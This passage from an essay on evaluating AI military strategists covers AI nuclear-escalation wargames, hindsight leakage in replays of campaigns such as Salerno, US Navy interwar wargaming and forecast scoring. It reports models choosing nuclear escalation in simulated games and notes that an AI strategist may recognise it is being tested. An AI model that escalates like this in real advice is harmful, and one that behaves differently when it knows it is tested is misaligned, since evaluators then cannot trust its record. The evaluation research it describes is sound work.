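In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the enemy's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The actions formed a ladder of 30 steps from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2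 reached it twice when the game's built-in accidents pushed its action higher up the ladder than it had chosen.

Payne's results show that a win rate can mislead. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost all four of its games against other models, while Claude escalated to threatening strategic nuclear attack and won all six of its games. In games with a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won six of eight. A buyer who looked only at wins would have favoured the more aggressive play with or without a deadline, and one who had tested GPT-5.2 only without deadlines would have thought it cautious.

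The numbers are small. If deadlines made no difference, there would be about a 3% chance of all six of GPT-5.2's wins coming in deadline games. Payne also notes that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed.

Researchers disagree about why the models escalate. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suggest that the models learned to escalate from their training text, in which strategists write much more about threats and resolve than about backing down. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, propose that a game's objectives drive escalation, rather than the models' disposition. They base this on a game between two nuclear powers with a border dispute. The AI players avoided war when they set their own agendas, and did so again after League and Dawson gave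 one side extra tactical nuclear weapons. But when that side received an explicit objective to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

They caution that three cases with a few runs each can't settle the matter. Their game also differed from Payne's in at least two ways, since their players had no set goals at first and wrote their own moves instead of picking from a menu. An experiment that varied the objective and the menu separately, with several models, would show how much each contributes. The models' dispositions probably matter too, because Payne's three models behaved quite differently in the same scenarios.

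If League and Dawson are right, that should not reassure anyone who plans to use an AI strategist. Their players used nuclear weapons when given an explicit objective, and military orders nearly always contain one.

Panda and Reddie object more broadly to games in which AI models play only each other. They argue that wargames exist to study human judgement, and that such games provide data on language models, not on people. Someone judging an AI strategist partly wants data on a language model, but the objection still applies to the opponent. A model backing down when another model threatens it is little guide to what a real government would do. Even human players know that nobody will die, and an AI strategist may recognise that it is in a test.

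Evaluators could use AI opponents to search thousands of games for plans that fail or lead to escalation, and reserve human experts for the cases that matter most. They would still have trouble finding enough experts. If Lamparth and colleagues' 21 teams each played one game, they would supply fewer than half of the 47 games needed to distinguish a 70% win rate from a 50% one.

### What a wargame report has to state

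Epstein proposes that anyone who publishes AI-refereed results should also publish a short account of how the referee worked and how often it disagreed with itself. A wargame offered as evidence about an AI strategist needs that and more. Its report should state:

- who the opponents were, what they knew about the AI, and whether they could choose their own plans
- how often a human staff won from the same side in the same scenario
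- what objective and deadline each side had, and what the sponsor counted as success before play began
- who or what the referees were, which adjudication method they used, and how many rulings changed when they judged the same moves again
- how many rulings each conclusion rests on
- how many games the sponsor started, including any it abandoned or restarted, and every change it made to the conditions
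- how far each side escalated, separately from who won

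## Replaying past campaigns

Past wars, unlike wargames, had real enemies and real results. Evaluators can put an AI strategist in the position of a past commander and compare its plan with what the commander did.

### How a replay works

The Allied landing at Salerno, in southern Italy, is a good example because both sides left detailed records. In August 1943 the Allies were finishing their conquest of Sicily and had to decide where to land on the mainland. They chose Salerno, partly because fighters based in Sicily could just reach it. General Mark Clark's troops landed on 9 September. On 13 September German tanks counterattacked and nearly split the beachhead, but the Allies held on, and within days the Germans began to withdraw.

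A replay of the choice of landing site would go like this:

1. Evaluators pick a date, say 15 August 1943, and assemble the reports, maps, orders and supply figures that Allied headquarters had that day.
2. They give the AI strategist this file and ask for a plan, with probabilities for events such as a German counterattack within a week of landing.
3. Experts compare the AI's plan with the one the Allies used, judging both by what headquarters knew at the time.
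4. Evaluators check the AI's predictions against the records of both sides.

It is hard to assemble a file that matches what was known at the time. Official histories published before 1974, when the Allies' breaking of German codes became widely known, leave out some of the best intelligence the commanders had. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) also warns that later editing and selection let hindsight into old records, and recommends using documents as they stood on the day. A historian's summary of Salerno, for example, will mention the German divisions that mattered and omit the false reports that Clark's staff also had to read.

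### Published replays

Few researchers have published anything like this, and none seem to have carried out all four steps. The closest study is *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models for Military Decision-Making* (Doumanas, Soularidis and Kotis, 2026). It gave three language models and six military officers the same ten battle scenarios, one of them Salerno, with the names, dates and places removed. The officers ranged from new lieutenants to colonels with over 32 years of experience. The models and officers had to predict the winner, the turning points and the consequences of each side's decisions. Two annotators checked each answer against about 30 facts per battle, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

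The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 0.874 out of 1 on a measure that rewards both accuracy and completeness, while the best officer, a captain, scored 0.893. The gap is small, and the study did not test whether it could be due to chance.

All nine participants also named the winner of all ten battles, which is suspicious. If the stronger side wins 80% of battles, someone who always picks the stronger side will get all ten right only about 11% of the time. The battle descriptions may have revealed the results. They came from a company that sells miniature models for wargames, and at least two of the battles never took place: a clash between NATO and the Warsaw Pact in 1977, and a Soviet advance against NATO-backed paratroopers in 1969. The scoring also rewarded participants for describing what happened, so the scores are weak evidence of whether their own plans were good.

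Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WARBENCH*, disguised 136 engagements fought since 1945 and had nine models write a course of action for each. Three AI judges scored the choice of targets, the allocation of forces, the timing and the protection of friendly troops. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.84 out of 1. But the study had no human staff for comparison, the scores did not depend on what happened in the real engagement, and all three judges were among the nine models tested.

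*WARBENCH* also shows why a replay should keep the confusion in the original file. Claude's score fell to 0.74 when the researchers deleted 40% of the information, and to 0.48 when they replaced 40% of it with conflicting reports. Tidying the file would therefore make the AI look more capable than it is.

### An AI that has read the ending

A language model was probably trained on dozens of accounts of Salerno. If it has memorized that German tanks attacked between the Sele and Calore rivers, it can put anti-tank guns there, and its plan will look brilliant.

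Researchers who study AI forecasting have the same problem when they *backtest*, which means asking a model to predict events that have already happened. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, found several ways for the answers to leak:

- The choice of question can reveal the answer. If someone in 2025 tests a model on whether Queen Elizabeth II will live to 100, and only uses questions that already have answers, the answer must be no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026. At least 3.8% of the questions in one set they examined, and 10% in another, had flaws of this kind.
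- Search engines don't reliably keep out later material. A search for "wuhan", limited to pages from before December 2018, prominently returned the city's virology institute, which became famous only in the pandemic.
- A model may know about events after its official *training cutoff*, the date when its training data supposedly ends.

Replays can give away the outcome. An AI asked to defend a Pacific naval base in the first week of December 1941 can guess from the date alone that an attack is coming. Evaluators can reduce this problem by including weeks when no attack came, and they should give the AI a fixed set of documents rather than a search engine.

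Even a faint memory of what happened can greatly improve an AI's score. Zhang and Stadie (2026) analysed this in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* using the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better. Suppose an AI without hindsight would give the German counterattack a 40% chance. Its score is (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36. If a vague memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the score falls by three-quarters, to 0.09.

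In this model, leaked knowledge of a campaign's outcome inflates scores most when the outcome surprised people at the time and the training data covered it well. Most famous campaigns meet both conditions, and they also have the best records for a replay.

### Trying to remove the hindsight

The easiest remedy is to tell the AI to ignore everything after a certain date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine models and 477 forecasting questions. Without the instruction, the models did much better on events from before their training cutoffs than on later ones. The instruction closed 48% of that gap overall, but only 33% for politics and geopolitics. Reading the models' reasoning didn't help to detect when they used knowledge from after the date. Models trained to reason at length almost never mentioned events after that date, yet they had larger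 gaps than the others.

These percentages are rough, because models may do better on older questions for reasons other than memorisation. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models only on events after their training cutoffs, which none could have memorised, and four still did better on the earlier events. They attribute this to the models' general knowledge being more current for events close to the cutoff.

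Better instructions help a model somewhat to set aside what it knows about later events. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, told a model that its knowledge ended in a given year, then asked whether a later war, battle or other event had ever occurred. With a plain instruction, it correctly answered no 72% of the time. When it first had to restate its cutoff and recall relevant facts from before that date, the figure rose to 90%. But planners rarely ask such questions. On questions where later events affected the answer only indirectly, which are closer to planning, none of the three models tested scored above 71%.

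Another option is to disguise the campaign. Doumanas and colleagues asked their models whether each scenario resembled a known battle, and the models never identified the right one. This is encouraging, but a model's memory of a battle can influence its plan even if it can't name the battle. Newer models may also recognise more of the disguised battles.

Disguising a campaign also removes useful information. In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) had language models predict cuts in companies' credit ratings from transcripts of calls with investors. Predictions were worse when the researchers masked names and numbers, even for events after the training cutoff, whose outcomes the models couldn't have remembered. The significance of a layoff of 10,000 people, for example, depends on whether the company is a failing retailer or a thriving technology company. Similarly,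 a planner at Salerno needs to know the distance from Sicily and the mountains around the beach, even though these details would help a model to recognise the campaign.

Researchers can also train a model only on old text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), by Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, describes a model trained on nothing published after that year. One of the largest such models, Talkie, was trained on 260 billion *tokens* (words or pieces of words) published before 1930, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026). For Salerno, evaluators would need a model with a cutoff shortly before the landing. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) mentions a family of models, Ranke-4B, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. The training data for these models doesn't reveal the outcome of campaigns after the cutoff, unless later text slipped in. But the models are tiny by current standards, so evaluators can learn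 little from their plans about those of a modern AI strategist.

The most convincing remedy is to use a war that began after the AI's training ended. Li, Li and Zhou (2026) did this in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, using the Middle East conflict that began in February 2026. They picked 11 moments over eight days, gave several models only the news published before each moment, and asked 42 questions with checkable answers. The models were more reliable on economics and logistics than on politics involving many parties.

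That study tested forecasts, not plans, and its 42 questions all concern one war, so they amount to far fewer than 42 independent trials. The remedy is also temporary, because once a new model has trained on news from 2026, evaluators have to wait for another war. They would benefit from saving a file on each new war as it unfolds.

### The enemy's missing answer

Even if hindsight were removed, the historical record would still be incomplete. It shows how the Germans responded to the landing at Salerno, but not what they would have done differently if the AI strategist had chosen to land elsewhere.

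Statisticians have a method for judging one decision-maker from another's record, called *off-policy evaluation*. It gives more weight to past cases in which the new decision-maker would have been likely to make the same choices:

estimated result for the AI = average of (recorded result × weight)

weight = (probability that the AI makes the recorded choice) / (probability that the commander made it), multiplied together for every decision in the campaign

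Suppose past commanders attacked half the time and waited half the time, while the AI would attack 70% of the time and wait 30%. Each attack in the record then counts 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 times, and each wait counts 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 times. This weighting works well when there are enough records of a single decision.

Reweighting past campaigns becomes unreliable when campaigns are long, because the weights for each decision multiply. If a single decision's weight can be as high as 1.4, the weights after 20 decisions range from almost zero to 1.4²⁰, or about 837, so a few campaigns dominate the average. A hundred recorded campaigns would then be only about as informative as five equally weighted ones. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that the number of records needed can grow exponentially with the number of decisions.

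Consider an AI that always makes the same choice in the same situation and has a 70% chance of agreeing with the historical commander on any given decision. If these chances are independent, it will agree on all 20 decisions in a campaign with probability 0.7²⁰, or about 1 in 1,250. It has a 51% chance of departing from history by the second decision. To find the 47 complete matches needed to tell a 70% win rate from a 50% one, evaluators would need records of almost 59,000 campaigns. If the AI agreed 95% of the time, 36% of campaigns would match throughout, but an AI that agrees with past commanders that often would add little to their judgment.

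Variants of the method don't reliably solve this. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019), in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, found that two popular variants do not always make the estimates more stable. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) compares how often each decision-maker ends up in each situation instead of multiplying the weights. That could suit a task such as routing supply convoys, where similar situations recur hundreds of times, but campaigns rarely resemble each other closely enough.

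The weights also require the probability that the commander would choose each option. Clark fought at Salerno once, and nobody knows how often he would have decided differently.

Evaluators can avoid some of this by scoring each decision separately. After each decision, they move the AI to the next real situation, regardless of what it chose. One campaign then supplies 20 choices to examine instead of one. However, the AI only faces situations that the historical commander created, so evaluators can't tell whether it copes with the consequences of its own plans.

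Once the AI makes a decision that differs from the historical one, a wargame or simulation has to supply what happens next, and its errors affect the result. Language models can play the enemy, but they reintroduce hindsight because their training data includes accounts of past wars. This applies to the models that *War and Peace (WarAgent)* (2023) used to play countries in the World Wars and explore what might have happened under different conditions. *BattleAgent* (2024) simulated four battles, including Crécy in 1346, and found that the casualties depended on which language model ran the simulation.

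### What a replay of Salerno can score

The table assumes that evaluators have dealt with hindsight, which would be difficult for so well known a campaign.

| Question about the AI's plan | Evidence | Can a replay score it? |
|---|---|---|
| Did it correctly judge which German forces were near the landing site? | German unit records | Yes |
| Were there enough ships, landing craft and fighters to carry it out? | Allied shipping and aircraft records | Yes |
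| Was the choice of landing site sensible, given what headquarters knew? | Expert comparison with the options the staff considered | Partly, because experts can rate the choice but not its result |
| If it chose Salerno, did it expect a major counterattack within a week? | The attack of 13 September | Yes, as a forecast, if the rest of the plan was close to the real one |
| How would the Germans have met a landing somewhere else? | German plans and the positions of their reserves | No, though the records rule out some responses |
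| Would it have captured Naples sooner or with fewer losses? | None | No |

Suppose the AI had chosen the Gulf of Gaeta, north of Naples, an alternative that Allied planners considered. Evaluators could check from aircraft records that fighters based in Sicily could not have protected the landing, and mark the plan down unless it provided air cover some other way. They could also use German records to work out which divisions were close enough to reach the beaches in two days. To find out whether those divisions would have come, evaluators would need people to play the German commanders, using only what the Germans knew.

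## How the US Navy tested its Pacific war plans, 1919 to 1941

A replay tests a plan against a war that is already over, but militaries usually test their plans before a war. The US Navy tested its plans for a war with Japan from 1919 to 1941 and then fought one, so historians can compare the tests with the actual war.

The planners called the United States Blue and Japan Orange. The Philippines were then an American possession, 4,767 nautical miles from Honolulu, and the Navy expected Japan to attack them. NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defence ministry, outlines War Plan Orange in three phases. The American fleet would rush to the western Pacific and seize bases there, then win control of the sea in a major battle between battleships, and finally cut off Japan's trade. On its way west, the fleet would have to pass the Mandates, island chains that Japan had governed since the First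 World War.

### Wargames at Newport

Officers studying at the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, spent most of their year playing wargames. In *The Blue Sword*, Vlahos (1980) counted the records of 318 games. Japan was the enemy in 127 of the 136 games that covered a whole campaign. In the 106 games about single battles, Japan was the enemy 49 times and Britain 52. Few officers expected to fight Britain, but the Royal Navy was the toughest opponent they could imagine.

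In a campaign game, players drew their ships' movements on tracing paper. Umpires copied both sides' tracings onto a master chart and told each side only what its crews would have seen. Once the fleets met, the game could move to a tiled floor, where players moved model ships in turns that each represented three minutes.

Gunfire took the longest to work out. The rules gave every ship a life, measured in hits from 14-inch shells: 15 to 20 for a battleship, three to five for a cruiser and about one for a destroyer. Umpires looked up how many hits a ship's guns would normally score in a turn, then reduced the number for anything that would make its fire less effective, such as damage, smoke or a change of course. Suppose a battleship would normally score two hits, but has lost a quarter of its guns and is under fire, which reduces its remaining hits by a fifth. It scores 2 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 1.2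 hits, or about 7% of the life of an enemy battleship rated at 18. Damage counted only in steps of 10%, so the target would keep fighting at full strength for at least another turn. One turn could require 45 such calculations and take an hour.

Friedman (2017) explains in *Winning a Future War* that the college's staff knew how often guns hit in target practice and in the First World War. They had much less evidence about aircraft. For example, nobody knew how accurate a dive bomber would be under fire from ships.

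### Fleet Problems at sea

From 1923 to 1940 the Navy also held 21 Fleet Problems, the large exercises that ended each year's training. The Tides of History's *Book Review* (2020) describes them as a way to test doctrine and tactics. The 1935 exercise covered about five million square miles of the Pacific. Rival admirals received a scenario and a mission and largely made their own plans. Umpires ruled on which attacks had hit, and afterwards the officers met to argue about what had happened.

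Ideas passed between the games and the fleet. In 1922 a student named Roscoe MacFall arranged his ships in circles instead of columns, because in the Mandates an attack could come from any direction. His classmate Chester Nimitz, who would command the Pacific Fleet in the war, became an aide to the admiral in charge of the US Fleet and persuaded him to try the formation at sea. The circular formation was standard by 1930 and later suited aircraft carriers well.

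The games also influenced ship design. Under the early rules, a carrier with a damaged flight deck was out of the campaign until a shipyard could repair it. This happened so often that the Navy asked for decks that crews could repair quickly. Friedman argues that without these decks, the United States would have had no working carrier in the Pacific at times in 1942 and 1943.

But umpires at sea used the college's rules, so an exercise was not an independent check on those rules. If the damage tables overrated torpedoes, both kinds of test would too. The 127 campaigns against Japan were not independent of each other either, so their effective sample size was probably far smaller than 127.

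### Two surprise attacks by carriers

In Fleet Problem IX, in January 1929, one fleet defended the Panama Canal and another attacked it. Rear Admiral Joseph Reeves took the new carrier *Saratoga* on a wide sweep to the south with one cruiser as escort. Two defending ships spotted *Saratoga*, but it still launched its aircraft, and the umpires ruled that the aircraft had destroyed the canal's locks. Later that day, the umpires ruled that *Saratoga* had been sunk.

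The raid suggested that a carrier could hit an important target on its own but would not last long once the enemy found it. The first lesson held up in the war. The second depended on air attacks being hard to intercept, and they became easier to intercept when defenders began using radar to direct their fighters. Carriers in the college's games had survived by operating singly, but later in the war they fought in powerful groups.

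Three years after the canal raid, the Army and Navy held a joint exercise to test the defences of Hawaii. Rear Admiral Harry Yarnell left the attackers' battleships behind and approached from the north-east, through rain squalls, with the carriers *Saratoga* and *Lexington*. At dawn on Sunday 7 February 1932, about 150 of their aircraft surprised Pearl Harbor. In popular accounts, the umpires declared the attack a complete success. The final report was more guarded and expressed doubt that carriers could attack Hawaii against strong air defences without heavy losses.

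Japan attacked Pearl Harbor with six carriers on Sunday 7 December 1941, also from the north, and again surprised the defenders. The exercise had demonstrated the danger almost ten years earlier, but commanders had not done enough to guard against it.

Friedman found no surviving Naval War College game that included an attack like the one on Pearl Harbor. The college taught players to weigh probable gains against probable losses, and under its rules an alert defence could have inflicted heavy losses on the Japanese. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who planned the real attack, was willing to lose carriers. An AI strategist's record could have the same gap if every test opponent shares the evaluators' idea of a sensible risk.

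### From a dash to a step-by-step advance

The most influential game, in 1933, tested the rush across the Pacific. Captain Wilbur Van Auken of the Naval War College's research department analysed it in *Operations Problem IV-1933* (1933). Ernest King, who would lead the whole Navy in the war, commanded Blue. The staff thought King's own plan would make a dull game, so he agreed to play another, which took the fleet south of the Mandates.

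Blue left Hawaii, turned south unexpectedly, and went undetected for a week. Then Orange found the fleet and launched two massed torpedo attacks at night. Three of Blue's battleships sank or slowed to below ten knots. Blue also lost a carrier and more than 30 destroyers, and 12 of its heavy cruisers were sunk, disabled or badly damaged. Orange lost nearly three-quarters of its destroyers, and both commanders still believed they had the stronger fleet. But Blue was more than 3,200 miles from Pearl Harbor, with no dockyard ahead, and Van Auken thought it would probably lose every ship damaged below the waterline.

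This was an easy test for Blue in two respects. Blue had the entire Navy, ready for war, although Van Auken expected no more than about half to be available. The organisers also gave it supply ships that could make 14 knots, because slower ones had held the fleet to 10 or 11 knots in previous games. Blue's losses were still about as bad as before, and, as with the JANUS simulation, failure under favourable assumptions is good evidence against a plan.

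However, the game helped Orange by assuming that its commander could communicate reliably with ships 4,000 miles away. Van Auken thought that without this assumption, Blue would quite probably have reached the western Pacific uninterrupted. The case against the dash was therefore stronger because it rested on the heavy losses in a series of games since 1927 rather than on this game alone.

In an essay for the Hoover Institution, Friedman says that the college's comments on the 1933 game led the Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's senior officer, to revise the war plan. Edward Miller's history *War Plan Orange* (1991) shows that planners had already been arguing for decades about whether to cross the Pacific quickly or gradually. The game probably helped to settle that argument.

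In later games, Blue, the American side, captured islands on the way and built bases on them. In two games in 1938, Blue advanced through Eniwetok, Ponape, Truk, Yap and Peleliu. In 1944, American forces captured Eniwetok and Peleliu and bypassed the other three. The strategy used in the games was sound, although the players did not correctly predict the route.

### How the tests compare with the war

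The table draws mainly on Friedman's comparison.

| Question | What the tests suggested | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| How would Japan fight? | It would wear down the American fleet with aircraft, submarines and night torpedo attacks, and save its battleships for later | Mostly as expected |
| How should the fleet cross the Pacific? | Step by step, capturing bases | It did so from late 1943 |
| How heavy would aircraft losses be? | Very heavy | Very heavy, and Japan trained too few new pilots |
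| What would decide the main battle? | Battleships | Mostly aircraft |
| Where would the fighting be? | Mainly the Mandates and the Philippines | Also the Solomon Islands, partly to defend Australia |

The Navy's worst technical failure was its torpedoes. American submarines went to war with the Mark 14, which ran about ten feet too deep and often exploded early or not at all. The Navy took until late 1943 to correct all the faults. Each torpedo cost about $10,000, so the Navy was reluctant to destroy any in tests. In 1926 it fired two live torpedoes with a new magnetic detonator at an old submarine. One passed under the submarine without exploding and the other sank it. The Navy didn't fire another live torpedo at a ship before the war. In exercises, crews used practice torpedoes set to pass under the target, and umpires counted those passes as hits, so a torpedo that ran too deep could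 go unnoticed.

One failure in two shots is consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 3% to 97%, but a useful test need not have been large. In 1943 the Navy dropped dummy warheads onto a steel plate, and the contact detonator failed in seven out of ten square hits. At that rate, five live shots, costing about $50,000, would have had a more than 99% chance of producing at least one failure (1 − 0.3⁵). The tight budget discouraged live tests, and the umpires' rule kept the Navy from seeing that it needed them.

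The Navy's failure at night fighting was different, because the games had shown the danger. According to NavWeaps, a website on naval weapons, Japan planned before the war to weaken the American fleet with submarines and raids, attack it at night, and finish it off with battleships at dawn. In August 1942, Japanese cruisers sank four Allied heavy cruisers in a single night off Savo Island. The main cause of the Navy's failure was limited training at sea. Friedman says that it held few large night exercises because they were dangerous and accidents were politically unacceptable. The games couldn't replace that practice, since players might spend an hour on three minutes of fighting. Van Auken had also doubted that any rules could cover everything that might happen at night.

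The Americans also misjudged Japan's weapons. Japan's Type 93 torpedo, later nicknamed the Long Lance, could travel more than 20,000 yards at high speed, over three times as far as the standard American destroyer torpedo at a similar speed. Japan kept it secret, and the college's rules reflected only what the US Navy knew. Prejudice may have added to the surprise by making officers slow to suspect that Japan had built a better torpedo. Vlahos describes a 1915 lecture at the college that listed an "absence of originality" among Japanese traits, and finds similar stereotypes in material from 1919, 1927 and 1939.

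The Navy misjudged what its own government would allow in a submarine war on trade. American submarines sank more than half of the merchant tonnage that Japan lost, but the college had never gamed a large campaign of this kind. Friedman says the games did show that it would work only if submarines attacked merchant ships without restriction, which Americans then considered unacceptable. The US government authorised such attacks within hours of Pearl Harbor. The scoring of exercises also did harm, because umpires tended to treat a submarine as lost once the enemy detected it, which rewarded cautious captains. In 1942 the Navy replaced nearly a third of its submarine captains for poor results.

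Nobody at the college foresaw the kamikaze pilots who crashed their aircraft into American ships from October 1944. Players in the college's games correctly predicted enormous losses of aircraft and pilots, and the US Navy prepared to replace them. But the players assumed Japan would do the same. By late 1944, most Japanese pilots had too little training to have much chance with ordinary attacks. Friedman says the college treated its enemies as Americans who happened to speak other languages. This habit helped it predict Japan's overall strategy, which followed from geography and the size of the two fleets, but didn't help it much in predicting what Japan would do when desperate.

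### Nimitz's claim

Nimitz said in a 1960 lecture at Newport that officers had gamed the war with Japan in so many ways that "nothing that happened during the war was a surprise", except the kamikazes (quoted in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Saving Nimitz's Graybook*). The defeat at Savo Island and the Navy's faulty torpedoes are enough to make that claim hard to accept.

Even where a game resembled the war, the resemblance may mean little, because some of the 127 campaigns against Japan were bound to look prophetic. In one played in 1929, American troops landed in the Philippines in October, the month they landed there in 1944. That would count as a forecast only if someone had picked out this game in advance as the one to believe. A fairer score would start from what officers concluded at the time, which *To Train the Fleet for War* (Nofi, 2010) sets out for each Fleet Problem.

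Other historians qualify Nimitz's claim. An essay from the Hoover Institution calls the lecture part of a "myth" and points out that the Navy's leaders often ignored the games. Friedman gives the games great credit for the victory but says they did not predict the course of the war in detail. Craig Felker's *Testing American Sea Power* (2007) argues that officers fitted new weapons into the battleship strategy they already believed in. Jon Scott Logel, of the Naval War College, writes for the Hoover Institution that the games succeeded by training officers to think and decide. He notes that John Lillard's *Playing War* emphasises the games' place in officers' education.

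The tests' contribution to victory is harder to judge because American shipyards and factories vastly outproduced Japan's. Friedman compares the US Navy with the British and Japanese navies, neither of which thought through a long Pacific campaign as thoroughly. The comparison supports the view that the games helped, but the navies differed in too many other ways to isolate the games' effect.

### The Japanese games before Midway

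Japan's navy also tested its plans in wargames. According to CIMSEC, an American naval think tank, the games led the navy to change parts of the Pearl Harbor attack but did not make its leaders look harder at a critical element of the Midway plan.

The best-known story about the Midway games comes from Masatake Okumiya, an umpire. In May 1942 he rolled dice for an attack by American aircraft based on Midway, got nine hits, and ruled that the Japanese carriers *Akagi* and *Kaga* had sunk. Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, who was running the game, reduced the hits to three and ruled that only *Kaga* had sunk. *Kaga* then returned for the next stage of the game. In the actual battle a month later, the Americans sank both carriers and two others.

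Ugaki's ruling was more reasonable than it sounds. In the real battle, aircraft based on Midway attacked the Japanese carriers repeatedly without hitting any. Dive bombers from American carriers did the damage. Still, after losing carriers in the game, the planners should have asked what would happen if American carriers were already nearby. Ugaki's change made that question easier to ignore, much as refloating the fleet did in Millennium Challenge 60 years later.

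Newport's staff interfered with their game in 1933 too, by replacing King's plan. But they didn't reverse the losses, and the Navy's senior officer acted on those losses.

### Applying the method to an AI strategist

Evaluators of an AI strategist could combine tests as the Navy did, using wargames to find weaknesses in the AI's plans and exercises to check whether crews can carry them out. They should improve on the Navy's method by having separate teams write the rules for the wargames and the exercises, and by firing enough live weapons to check the assumptions that both share.

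The way the Navy learned from failure would be harder to copy. Van Auken understood the dash across the Pacific well enough to explain that it was flawed because damaged ships had nowhere to go for repairs. That explanation suggested capturing bases on the way, which still made sense when the real war turned out differently from the game. If an AI strategist's opaque plan lost the same ships, evaluators could see when and where, but they might not be able to tell whether the AI had underestimated torpedoes or had accepted the losses for a good reason. They therefore wouldn't know which of its other plans to distrust.

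The Navy's tests also trained the people who later fought. By December 1941, all but one of its admirals had graduated from the Naval War College. StrategyPage adds that slow promotion and low turnover helped the fleet train very well. When Japan wrecked the battleships at the centre of the war plan, these officers could devise another way to fight. Officers who had spent 20 years watching an AI play war games would probably have learned much less.

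An AI strategist would have one advantage over these officers, because the same version could play thousands of games and then plan the war. The Navy, by contrast, transferred King to another post before the 1933 game reached its decisive battle.

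## Using scored forecasts as a faster record

A campaign may take years to succeed or fail, but many of the predictions behind its plan prove right or wrong within days. An AI strategist that can't explain why its plan should work can still forecast an 80% chance that a bridge will be down by Friday, or a 30% chance that the enemy's reserves will move within 48 hours. Evaluators can check hundreds of these forecasts before the campaign ends.

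The forecasts have to be numbers. In 1961, American officers who reviewed the plan for the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba put its chance of success at about 30%, but wrote in their report to President Kennedy only that it had "a fair chance". Kennedy took that as encouragement, but the report's author had meant "not too good".

### Scoring a forecast

Suppose the AI strategist gives the bridge an 80% chance of falling. Its Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, is 0.04 if the bridge falls and 0.64 if it stands. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25.

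Forecasters get the best expected Brier score by stating what they believe. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability *p* but states *q*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

Only the last term depends on the statement, and it is zero when *q* equals *p*. A scoring rule with this property is called *strictly proper*. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) gives another popular example, the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

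*Calibration* means that events given an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. *Resolution* means separating the events that will happen from those that won't. In this invented example, three forecasters answer the same 100 questions, and half of the events happen.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Events that happened | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who always answers 50% | 50% on all 100 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
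| Human staff | 30% on 50 questions, 70% on the other 50 | 15 and 35 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| AI strategist | 10% on 50 questions, 90% on the other 50 | 10 and 40 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The columns are related by

Brier score = *b*(1 − *b*) − resolution + calibration error

where *b* is the share of all the events that happened, here 0.5. The calibration error is the squared gap between the stated probability and the share of events that happened at that probability, averaged over the questions. For the AI it is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01. Resolution is the average squared gap between that share and *b*, or (0.8 − 0.5)² = 0.09.

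The AI has the best score even though it is overconfident, and its overconfidence could matter more to a commander than the 0.01 suggests. If a plan depends on five independent events and the AI gives each a 90% chance, the plan appears to have a 59% chance of working. If each event really has an 80% chance, the plan has a 33% chance.

### How many questions it takes

Suppose the AI strategist's average Brier score is 0.02 better than the staff's. That is a realistic gap: in October 2025, superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, scored 0.081 on one leading test against 0.101 for the best AI model, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. Suppose also that the difference between the two scores varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.15. With the same error risks as in the campaign calculations, the number of questions needed is

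*n* = [ (1.96 + 0.84) × 0.15 / 0.02 ]² ≈ 440

Distinguishing a 70% win rate from a 50% one takes 47 campaigns, or about 95 years of wars. An office that set an AI strategist ten unrelated forecasting questions a week would have enough scored forecasts for a track record in less than a year.

But questions from one campaign are related. If the AI misjudges the enemy's fuel supply, it may get dozens of forecasts wrong for the same reason. With 50 questions per campaign and a correlation of 0.2 between their score differences, the required number of questions rises by a factor of 10.8 (the design effect), to about 4,800 questions from 95 campaigns. Asking more questions about each campaign only modestly reduces the number of campaigns needed, from 123 with ten questions each to 88 with an unlimited number. If the correlation were only 0.05, 50 questions from each of about 30 campaigns would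 be enough.

It is better to ask a few questions about each of many unrelated situations, including foreign wars and exercises, than hundreds about one campaign. A large number of forecasts can also be misleading, because many of them may be about the same event. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) reports on a tournament in which 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts over two years, but on only 199 events.

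### How well AI systems forecast

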